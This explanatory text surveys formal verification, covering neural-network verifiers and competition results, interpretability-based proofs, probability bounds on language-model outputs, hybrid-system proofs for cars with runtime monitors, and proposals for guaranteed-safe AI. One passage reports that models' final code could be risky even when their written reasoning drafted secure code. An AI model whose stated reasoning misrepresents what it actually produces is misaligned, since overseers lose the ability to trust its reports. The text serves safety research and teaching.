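For colour images, ε is often 2/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 2. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the number of images this close to it can have more than 2,000 digits. A proof covers all of them, but it doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't apply to images further away.

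### How bounds spread and loosen

The proofs that need the least computation use interval arithmetic. The verifier starts with the range of each input, calculates the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, the network is robust for all inputs in the starting ranges.

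The ranges are always wide enough, but they can be much too wide. Take a tiny network with two identical neurons, one of which is subtracted from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1

The true value of y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1], so y could be as low as 0 − 1 or as high as 1 − 0, a range of [−1, 1]. This range is too wide because the method does not track that both neurons depend on the same x.

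Splitting the input range in half tightens the bound. If x is in [0, 0.5], each neuron is in [0, 0.5] and y is in [−0.5, 0.5]. If x is in [0.5, 1], y is again in [−0.5, 0.5]. This proves that y ≤ 0.5 but takes twice the work. Proving that y ≤ 0.01 this way would take 100 pieces, even though this network has only one input. Halving the range of every value in a 32-by-32 colour image would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

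The looseness also grows with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals for some of the middle layers of networks that read handwritten digits. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer network.

Better verifiers keep each bound as a formula in the original input, so that terms can cancel. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, and y = x − x = 0. It is harder when x can be negative, because ReLU then has a bend in it. For x between −1 and 1, the verifier can trap it between two straight lines:

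λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any slope λ from 0 to 1

It follows that y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λx. With λ = 0 this proves only that y ≤ 1, but with λ = ½ it proves that y ≤ ½. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, searches for slopes that give tighter bounds.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split on a neuron instead of an input. It then checks two cases separately, x ≥ 0, where ReLU(x) = x, and x < 0, where ReLU(x) = 0. In both cases y is 0, so one split is enough in this example. This method, called branch and bound, will eventually decide whether any such property holds, but it may need up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n undecided neurons.

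### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 hidden neurons, when other dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

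Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so a fault could lie between the tested points.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a counterexample, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after several repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

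They proved, for 42 networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault that simulations had suggested. Another property failed on 35 networks, but they later judged this behaviour acceptable. The proofs covered only the advice, not whether an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

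Computing time rose steeply with the size of the region. For one input, proving robustness within 0.01 took 6 seconds, but proving it within 0.1 took four hours. Proving one property on 41 networks took more than four days of computing in total, and the verifier timed out on the other four networks.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but every known method that can always find one or rule one out takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof shows how to turn a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network, so a fast verifier for every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Many real networks are much easier to verify than the worst case, so better tools may still help.

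### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Those tools compete each year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,618 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition had 24 main sets of problems, up from the 16 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

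| Networks | Weights | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same label throughout a region | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | robust to changes in chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

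Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems had taken days in 2017. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, but linear bounds also suit graphics processors, which can work on thousands of cases at once.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem. Some of those problems change only one pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. The transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, were tested on problems that change every pixel and involve functions that are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the transformer problem set leaves out cases that a simple method could prove.

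Most of these properties concern inputs near a single example, but a few cover every input the network can receive. In one set of problems, a network marks out the safe states of a simple control task with only two to six variables. The verifier must prove that the marked region contains no forbidden state and that no step leads out of it, which makes the region an inductive invariant. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

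Networks are easier to verify if developers train them for it, but they then make more mistakes. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stays the same when every colour value shifts by up to 2. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove this stability for only 60.3%, partly because it ran out of time on one image in seven. When the permitted shift was 8, a network trained for it labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Each proof covers every permitted shift to one test image, but the share of new images that would be labelled correctly despite such shifts can only be inferred from behaviour on the test images.

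Verifiers can be wrong. In the main competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the problem set excludes nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually, so that users don't have to trust the tools.

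AI is making verifiers easier to build. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and gave no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

These verifiers treat a network as a mass of numbers. Researchers who understood how it reached its answers might be able to prove more with less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

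There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by running them all, but this proof is long. To shorten it, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of the input. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so the largest dominates, and then they copy the number that received the most attention.

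The researchers turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a lower limit on accuracy. The table gives four of them, with the number of arithmetic operations as a measure of proof length:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention picks the largest number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
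| The same, without a refined way of adding bounds | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

Dividing the network into parts made the proof about four million times shorter and lost less than five percentage points. Shortening it by a further factor of 16 lost another 25 points. The last row shows how much the details matter. When two quantities both depend on a number k, the cruder method lets k take a different value in each. Interval arithmetic has the same flaw when applied to ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

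*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact proofs method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case limit. The limit is true even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation gives a weaker limit, so compact proofs can also be used to grade explanations.

These limits are on average accuracy, which is different from a safety invariant. A network with 99.92% accuracy still gets about 13,000 inputs wrong. The method also works poorly on the parts of a network that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues had to assume that small unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way. In one case this made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established almost nothing.

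The problem gets worse in deeper networks. Suppose each layer can magnify the error it receives by a factor K and adds a new error d of its own. The error after layer n then satisfies

errorₙ ≤ K × errorₙ₋₁ + d

If K is 2 and d is 0.01, the limit after 20 layers is more than 10,000, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a bound of this form to address another limitation: researchers have had to write each compact proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of recognisable features. The paper explains how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. In tests on a language model with 33 million weights, the resulting bounds were informative for a single layer of one kind but not for the whole network. One source of error is that several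 features can affect the same neuron. When the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, up from 10%.

Other researchers are trying to prove smaller statements about how a language model works. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves facts about attention, such as which word receives the most, for every input in a set of similar inputs. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using the usual region of radius ε as the set gave the same uninformative result for two attention components, but using a region shaped around paraphrases of a sentence distinguished them.

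### Bounds on what a language model will write

When a language model samples its next token at random, almost every token has a nonzero probability, so a strict invariant such as "the model never writes a private email address" is usually false unless other software filters the tokens. A proof can still set an upper limit on how often the model writes one.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate such limits without sampling. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses to a prompt, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. It always extends the most likely unfinished response. When a response is complete, a checking program decides whether it is acceptable. At any moment,

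total probability of responses found acceptable ≤ P ≤ 1 − total probability of responses found unacceptable

where P is the true probability of an acceptable response. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.6 and is acceptable, and another has a probability of 0.3 and isn't. After checking just these two, BEAVER has proved that P is between 0.6 and 0.7. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible responses of 32 tokens, but it can ignore the rest if this range is narrow enough. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration settles every response above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

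The experiments covered five language models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights, far larger than anything in the verification competition. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if P was provably below 90% and safe if P was provably at least 90%.

Among prompts that invited toxic text, Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 and safe on one, while Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. The rest were undecided. But Qwen3-4B was almost as likely as Gemma to write insecure code, so a model's results on one task didn't predict its results on another. Each prompt took about two minutes, and running 32 at a time finished a whole task in under 25 minutes.

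BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task as a sampling method. But the sampling method also had to give certain limits, so it could count only the exact responses it had sampled. For Gemma, it put the average value of P between 2% and 95%, compared with 3% to 32% for BEAVER. An ordinary statistical estimate would do much better than the sampling method did, because the same budget allows about 80 full responses to a prompt, enough for a 95% confidence range roughly 20 percentage points wide. BEAVER's advantage over such an estimate is that its limits hold with certainty for each prompt.

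The tool can also test whether a model's written reasoning is a good guide to its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues gave two models coding tasks and looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. The final answer was still provably risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

These results cover responses of at most 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others, because the number of likely responses grows quickly with length. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, which developers have but most outside evaluators of closed models don't. A prompt classed as "safe" may still produce an unacceptable response up to 10% of the time. Each result covers a single prompt, so a claim about prompts in general still requires sampling prompts. From such a sample, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their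 email prompts are risky for every model.

### Expensive proofs and missing formulas

Proving a property of a neural network requires a formula that states the property and enough computation to prove it. Robustness can be written as a formula, but the largest image classifiers are too big for current methods to prove it. Nobody has written a formula for honesty, so engineers couldn't prove that a chatbot is honest even if a computer could instantly decide whether any formula about a network is true. A perfect formula for honesty would still be of little use today for a model with billions of weights, because the proof would take too much computation.

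Nearly all the progress since 2017 has been in reducing the computing resources that verification needs, and none of the methods described here makes it easier to define honesty. Linear bounds and branch and bound reduce the number of cases a verifier must examine. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two processors, which nearly halved the peak memory needed for one very wide network. Compact proofs replace exhaustive checking with an explanation, although so far only for very small networks.

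A new version of the competition's specification language can express more kinds of property, including comparisons between two networks. That helps with properties that already have a mathematical definition. Ladner and colleagues also include problems meant to help chatbots disclose that they aren't human and avoid giving harmful medical advice, but the formulas leave out much of these goals. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier labels the list. The verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout a box containing several paraphrases of a sentence. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

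In place of a formula, BEAVER accepts any program that always gives the same verdict on the same text. For toxicity, the program is Detoxify, another neural network, and a response fails if the whole response or any opening part of it scores 0.5 or more. The limits are exact, but like the travel agent's hotel ratings, they depend on an AI model's judgement. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

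Moon and Varshney argue that no method aimed at the AI model itself can give a universal guarantee, because each depends on the model's learned behaviour. The ACAS Xu proofs are an exception, since they cover every input in a stated range and depend only on fixed weights. For large language models the claim is right in practice, and a faster verifier wouldn't make it possible to guarantee honesty.

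A formula for honesty would probably have to compare a model's output with its internal representation of what is true. Research into how networks work might one day identify that representation. But the evidence that a pattern of activity represents a belief would come from experiments on the model, so even a proof of honesty based on that pattern would rest partly on behavioural inference.

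## Can safety in the physical world be proved?

To prove that an aircraft following the ACAS Xu networks' advice avoids a collision, engineers need a model that includes the aircraft's motion. Software changes in steps, such as when it decides to brake, but a vehicle keeps moving between decisions. Engineers call a model that combines both kinds of change a hybrid system.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a logic for proving statements about hybrid systems. A typical safety statement has the form

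start → [(control; motion)*] safe

This means that if the starting conditions hold, "safe" is true after any number of rounds in which the software makes a decision and the vehicle then moves. KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are theorem provers for this logic. Researchers have used KeYmaera X to verify robots that avoid obstacles, railway control and ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems to which ACAS Xu belongs.

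### When may a car accelerate?

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) works through the example of a car on a straight road that must not pass a stop sign. Let d be the distance to the sign, v the car's speed, a its acceleration, b its braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions.

A car that brakes from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). If it accelerates for one full cycle before braking:

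- It travels vT + aT²/2 while accelerating.
- Its speed rises to v + aT.
- It then needs (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop, which equals v²/(2b) + (a/b)(aT²/2 + vT).

Adding the two distances gives the rule for when the car may accelerate:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, this comes to 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or 42.8 metres. The car needs 40 metres to stop from its current speed and another 2.8 metres to allow for one more cycle of acceleration. That last term grows with speed, so a fixed safety margin couldn't replace it.

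The proof works like the payment agent's. The condition d ≥ 0, which means the car hasn't passed the sign, is true in every reachable state. But it isn't inductive, because a car one metre from the sign at 20 m/s satisfies it and is about to break it. The inductive invariant is

d ≥ v²/(2b)

The stopping distance is like the agent's pending money, since the car can't stop without using that much road. Braking is like settling a payment. While the car brakes, d and v²/(2b) both fall at a rate of v, so the difference between them stays the same. This holds at every instant of braking, so there is no need to calculate the car's position at each one. Accelerating is like making a reservation, so it needs a guard, which the rule above provides.

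Quesel and colleagues also show how a prover can help find such a condition. When they let the car accelerate without restriction, KeYmaera produced a counterexample with a speed of 986, which the model allowed although no car could reach it. The failed proof also left an unproved formula, b ≥ v²/(2d), which is the inductive invariant rearranged.

A mistake in the model of motion can make a proof worthless. In another example, cruise control has to keep a car at or below a set speed, but the first version of the model only allows motion at or below that speed. KeYmaera can therefore prove that the car never goes too fast, even if the controller always accelerates. The solution is to make speeding possible in the model and then prove that the controller prevents it.

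### The same theorem on a wet road

Suppose rain reduces the car's braking to 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s now takes at least 66.7 metres. If the car is 42.8 metres from a stationary lorry, the rule for dry roads lets it accelerate for one more cycle. It then brakes as hard as it can and hits the lorry at 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). The theorem is still true, because it only covers cars that can brake at the assumed rate.

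The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a computer acts on the world through a model of it. A proof can show that a program fits a specification stated in terms of that model, but the proof doesn't show that the model fits the world. One of his examples was an American radar station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 after detecting the rising moon. A proof that the software correctly classified echoes according to its model would not have helped if the model left out the moon.

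Platzer makes a similar point with a bouncing ball. He proves that a ball in a simple model never rises above its starting height, then imagines renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car". KeYmaera X would still accept the proof, but it would not make any car safer.

For the wet road, an engineer can put a lower braking rate into the rule:

| Assumed braking | Distance needed to accelerate at 20 m/s |
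|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| 3 m/s² | 70.0 m |
| 1 m/s² | 206.0 m |

The same theorem justifies all three distances. Quesel and colleagues also prove a version in which road conditions weaken the brakes by an unknown factor, as long as that factor has a known lower limit. To find that limit, someone has to measure how cars brake on different surfaces and infer the worst case from a sample, so the guarantee depends partly on behavioural inference.

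### Monitors that compare the model with the road

Engineers can also check the model's assumptions while the car is driving. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, assume that every model differs from the real world in some way. Their method takes a proved model and generates monitors, which are conditions the car's computer checks during the drive. It also generates a proof that the safety result applies to the current drive as long as the monitors pass. If a monitor fails, the car switches to a fallback action, such as braking.

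*Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks whether each decision follows the proved rules, for example, whether the car had enough room to accelerate. A model monitor also checks whether the car then moved as the equations predicted.

On the wet road, the controller monitor passes because the car has the 42.8 metres that the rule requires. After one cycle of acceleration, its speed is 20.2 m/s. The model predicts that a tenth of a second of braking will reduce this to 19.7 m/s, but the speed falls only to 19.9 m/s, so the model monitor fails. By then the car has 38.8 metres left and needs 66.0 metres to stop, so it crashes even though the monitor detected the false assumption at the first opportunity.

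Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Otherwise, the fallback is a best effort. If braking might be as low as 3 m/s², the car has to keep the 70-metre distance all along. A monitor can do more if it detects the false assumption before anyone's safety depends on it, for instance if the car had to brake hard earlier in the same rain.

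A failed monitor shows only that the proof no longer applies, and the system may still be safe. Platzer's model assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces. A real ball does lose energy, so it fails the monitors, even though it stays below its starting height as the theorem requires.

This approach also works when a car learns to drive by trial and error. In Fulton and Platzer's method, as long as the model monitor passes, a learning program may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. They prove that, however the program learns, it never reaches an unsafe state if the equations of motion are accurate. As with an agent framework, the proof covers every choice the program could make. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies KeYmaera X to a car controlled by a neural network.

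If the model monitor fails, Fulton and Platzer's method stops restricting the program to the permitted actions, because those actions are no longer known to be safe. The program then receives a reward for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. In experiments, this quickly brought the program back to situations that the model describes well, but there is no proof that it avoids a collision on the way.

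The monitors also rely on the car's sensors. If a camera misses the lorry, the car's computer will calculate d from the wrong object, and both monitors may pass. Fulton and Platzer treat perception as a separate problem, and their proofs cover only planning and control. Processors also can't represent the exact real numbers that the monitors' formulas use. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that turns a proved model into machine code, with a chain of proofs connecting the two.

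### Proofs that depend on other drivers

A stop sign doesn't move, but most of the things a car could hit do. Researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017 to prove that a car can drive safely among other vehicles. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that each RSS rule pairs a condition the car can check from current measurements with a "proper response" for when the condition is about to fail. The rule reduces future safety to a check the car can make now, as the inequality d ≥ v²/(2b) does for the stop sign.

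*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the rule for following another car. The car behind may accelerate throughout its response time and then brake comfortably, while the car in front may make an emergency stop. If v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, b comfortable braking and B the hardest braking the front car can manage, the gap between them has to exceed

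v₁T + aT²/2 + (v₁ + aT)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

The first three terms are the distance from the stop-sign example, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and B is 8 m/s², the front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap falls from 42.8 to 17.8 metres.

The shorter gap is enough only if the front car travels its full 25 metres before stopping. If it hits a lorry and stops dead, the car behind can't stop in time. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proofs require every road user, not just the automated car, to respect certain constraints. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to systems that assist human drivers, likewise offers its formal guarantees "when all agents comply with RSS". If some drivers don't comply, the theorem is still true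 but doesn't guarantee that there will be no collisions.

RSS can supervise a driving system that nobody has verified. That system drives until the distance condition fails, then a simpler controller brakes until the gap is comfortably large again and hands control back. But the condition uses only positions and speeds, and assumes the braking rates. On the wet road, the condition would still hold until the gap fell to 17.8 metres, when the car would already be too close. A ModelPlex model monitor would at least detect that the brakes were weaker than expected.

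*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines RSS under varied and uncertain road conditions. A car that assumes the worst everywhere will leave enormous gaps, which limits its permissiveness, the paper's term for how freely a system can operate without breaking its safety constraints. The alternative is to divide driving conditions into small sets, each with its own parameters. The car can then follow more closely on a dry road than on ice, but it has to recognise which set applies. The uncertainty about braking becomes uncertainty about whether the car has chosen the right set, and estimating that requires observations of real driving.

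### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of argument to AI systems in general. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, and that developers should provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

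- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In the stop-sign example, the equations of motion are the world model, the condition d ≥ 0 is the specification, and KeYmaera is the verifier.

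The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. The strongest kind is a proof that the system always meets its specification. A weaker kind is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier uses more computing power. They rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it:

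| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | the opinions of human judges |
| 2 | a learned source of causal models, tested against models that people have made | natural language, interpreted by an AI system |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written formulas for limited properties |
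| 4 | models proved to agree with the laws of physics | formulas in which neural networks define some human concepts |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | formulas that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | everything that people might want, in every context |

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models that engineers write by hand to reach level 4 or 5. The stop-sign model doesn't seem to reach either level, because nobody has derived its braking rate from the laws of physics. It is closer to level 3, where the evidence is that experts have examined the model and found it reasonable.

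They also give a simple formula for combining a proof with doubt about its world model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Unlike an inductive invariant, this guarantee weakens with every step, because the world model could be wrong at each one. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For the hour to be safe with 99% probability, ε has to be below about 1 in 3.6 million. To show this with 95% confidence from error-free trials alone, engineers need about 10.7 million steps, or 300 hours of driving. They would need the same amount of driving to show a 99% chance of a safe hour without any proof. The proof reduces the testing needed only if other evidence, such as knowledge of physics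 or tests of individual parts, supports a low value of ε.

Such evidence can be very effective. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to a better theoretical understanding of civil engineering. This is a good argument for explicit models but a weaker one for formal proof, since engineers achieved much of the improvement without computer-checked proofs.

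When the paper appeared, Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where he designed the Safeguarded AI research programme around the same three components. According to its founding document, the programme likewise aims for a limit on the probability of harm, not a guarantee that harm is impossible.

### Viruses, brains and missing measurements

The stop-sign model uses a few numbers to describe a car, but many of the most serious risks from AI involve living things. Suppose an AI system designs DNA sequences, and its specification is that none of them could be used to harm a person. A world model for this specification would have to predict what each sequence does inside a human body.

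Biology doesn't yet have such a model. In 2022, researchers published a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterial cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Collecting the starting data would also be hard. In 2024, scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

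Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model, one of which is that the basic physics is already known. Current theories appear to be completely accurate except in extreme conditions that today's AI systems don't create. In an approach they credit to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, researchers would prove that simpler models agree with these theories, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. But physical laws only describe how a situation develops from a given start, so someone would still have to measure the starting conditions, such as how much water is on the road or which cells a patient has.

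Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow for every braking rate from 1 to 5 m/s², or every action a person might take, without predicting which will occur. This avoids overstating the guarantee but can make it useless in practice. The car that allows for braking at only 1 m/s² has to leave 206 metres, and a world model that allows for anything a chatbot's user might do with an answer will rule out most answers.

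A third answer concerns AI systems that are dangerous because they can reliably carry out complicated plans. The argument is that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to do that, an adequate world model must be possible. But an AI system could be very good at planning without having a world model that could support a safety guarantee. Someone carrying out a plan needs to find only one route to success and can correct mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every route to harm, including those nobody has thought of.

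Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage over tests with unwritten assumptions. A reviewer can see "b = 5 m/s²" in the stop-sign model and ask whether it still holds in rain. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and writing assumptions down doesn't help with one that everybody has overlooked.

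### What Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee

The completeness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel establishes that if a statement is true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, then it has a proof from those axioms. This may seem to imply that any safe system must have a proof of its safety.

But this doesn't apply to a statement that is merely true of one real car. Suppose the axioms are the equations of motion, the rule for accelerating, and the claim that the brakes always slow the car by at least 5 m/s². Then we can prove that a car following the rule stops in time. On a wet road the claim about the brakes is false, so the proof doesn't establish whether the car stops in time there.

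If the claim about the brakes is removed, the remaining axioms allow for wet roads as well as dry ones. On some wet roads the car doesn't stop in time, so there is no proof from these axioms that it always does. A car that is only ever driven on dry roads and never runs a stop sign is safe in fact, but its safety still doesn't follow from the axioms.

The argument has a problem even within mathematics. Gödel's theorem concerns first-order logic, which can't fully express "any finite number of steps". Quesel and colleagues point out that the safety of hybrid systems isn't even semi-decidable, so no program can confirm every true safety statement about them, however long it runs. If every such statement had a proof in some fixed system, a computer could confirm it by trying all possible proofs in turn. So for any sound proof system, some modelled machines are safe but can't be proved safe in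 it. Platzer's logic is complete only if we take the true facts about differential equations as given.

Engineers can often avoid this second problem by designing machines to be easy to verify, as with the rule for accelerating. They can't avoid the first in the same way, because evidence for the axioms has to come from outside the proof.

### Smaller claims and faster rivals

Safety proofs for physical machines are more promising when the specification avoids the parts of the world that are hardest to model. For example, nobody can prove that every DNA sequence a synthesis machine makes is harmless, but engineers could try to prove that its software allows only sequences with a valid digital signature from a safety authority. The second claim is about software, so proving it doesn't require a model of the human body.

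The people who sign the sequences then have to judge whether each one is dangerous, and they can make mistakes. Someone could also replace the machine's controller or build a machine without the check. Inspectors would have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof and that nobody has altered it. But the proof would still remove one way of obtaining a dangerous sequence, and the remaining ways would be easier to list.

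Competition is another obstacle. A developer who has to build and check a world model will usually take longer than one who doesn't, and the resulting system may have to be more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems with guarantees can still compete with those without. But passengers might prefer a taxi that follows other cars at a normal distance to one that stays 206 metres back in case of ice, especially if the first has a crash record as good as Waymo's.

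AI is making proofs much easier to produce, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show. This gain may not extend as easily to world models. A program can check a proof from its text alone, but checking a world model's description of how tyres grip a wet road requires testing tyres on wet roads.

Regulation can prevent manufacturers from gaining a competitive advantage by skipping safety work. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass demanding safety certification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to meet similar requirements. A regulator could then require them to state their assumptions about the world and provide evidence for each one, even where they can't give a complete proof.

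## Does the specification say what was meant?

A proof can rest on an accurate world model and still establish the wrong thing. A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that this leaves two questions open: whether the system model matches the real program, and whether the specification expresses what people want. The payment agent could have a valid proof and still fail its user through any of these faults:

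| Fault | What someone proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A needed property is missing | The agent never spends more than 100 | It pays a merchant the user never approved |
| The property is too weak | No single reservation exceeds 100 | Two reservations of 60 take spending to 120 |
| The assumptions can never be true | If pending is below zero, the agent stays within budget | Anything, because pending is never below zero |
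| The system model doesn't match the code | An agent that checks the budget and reserves the money in one step never overspends | The code does this in two steps, so two purchases can pass the check before it records either |

A specification can also be too strong, so that a correct program can't meet it. This wastes time, but people are more likely to notice it because the proof fails.

### Conditions that wrong programs can meet

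*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes a mistake that newcomers to verification often make when they specify a sorting program. They require only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this condition, so a verifier will accept it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

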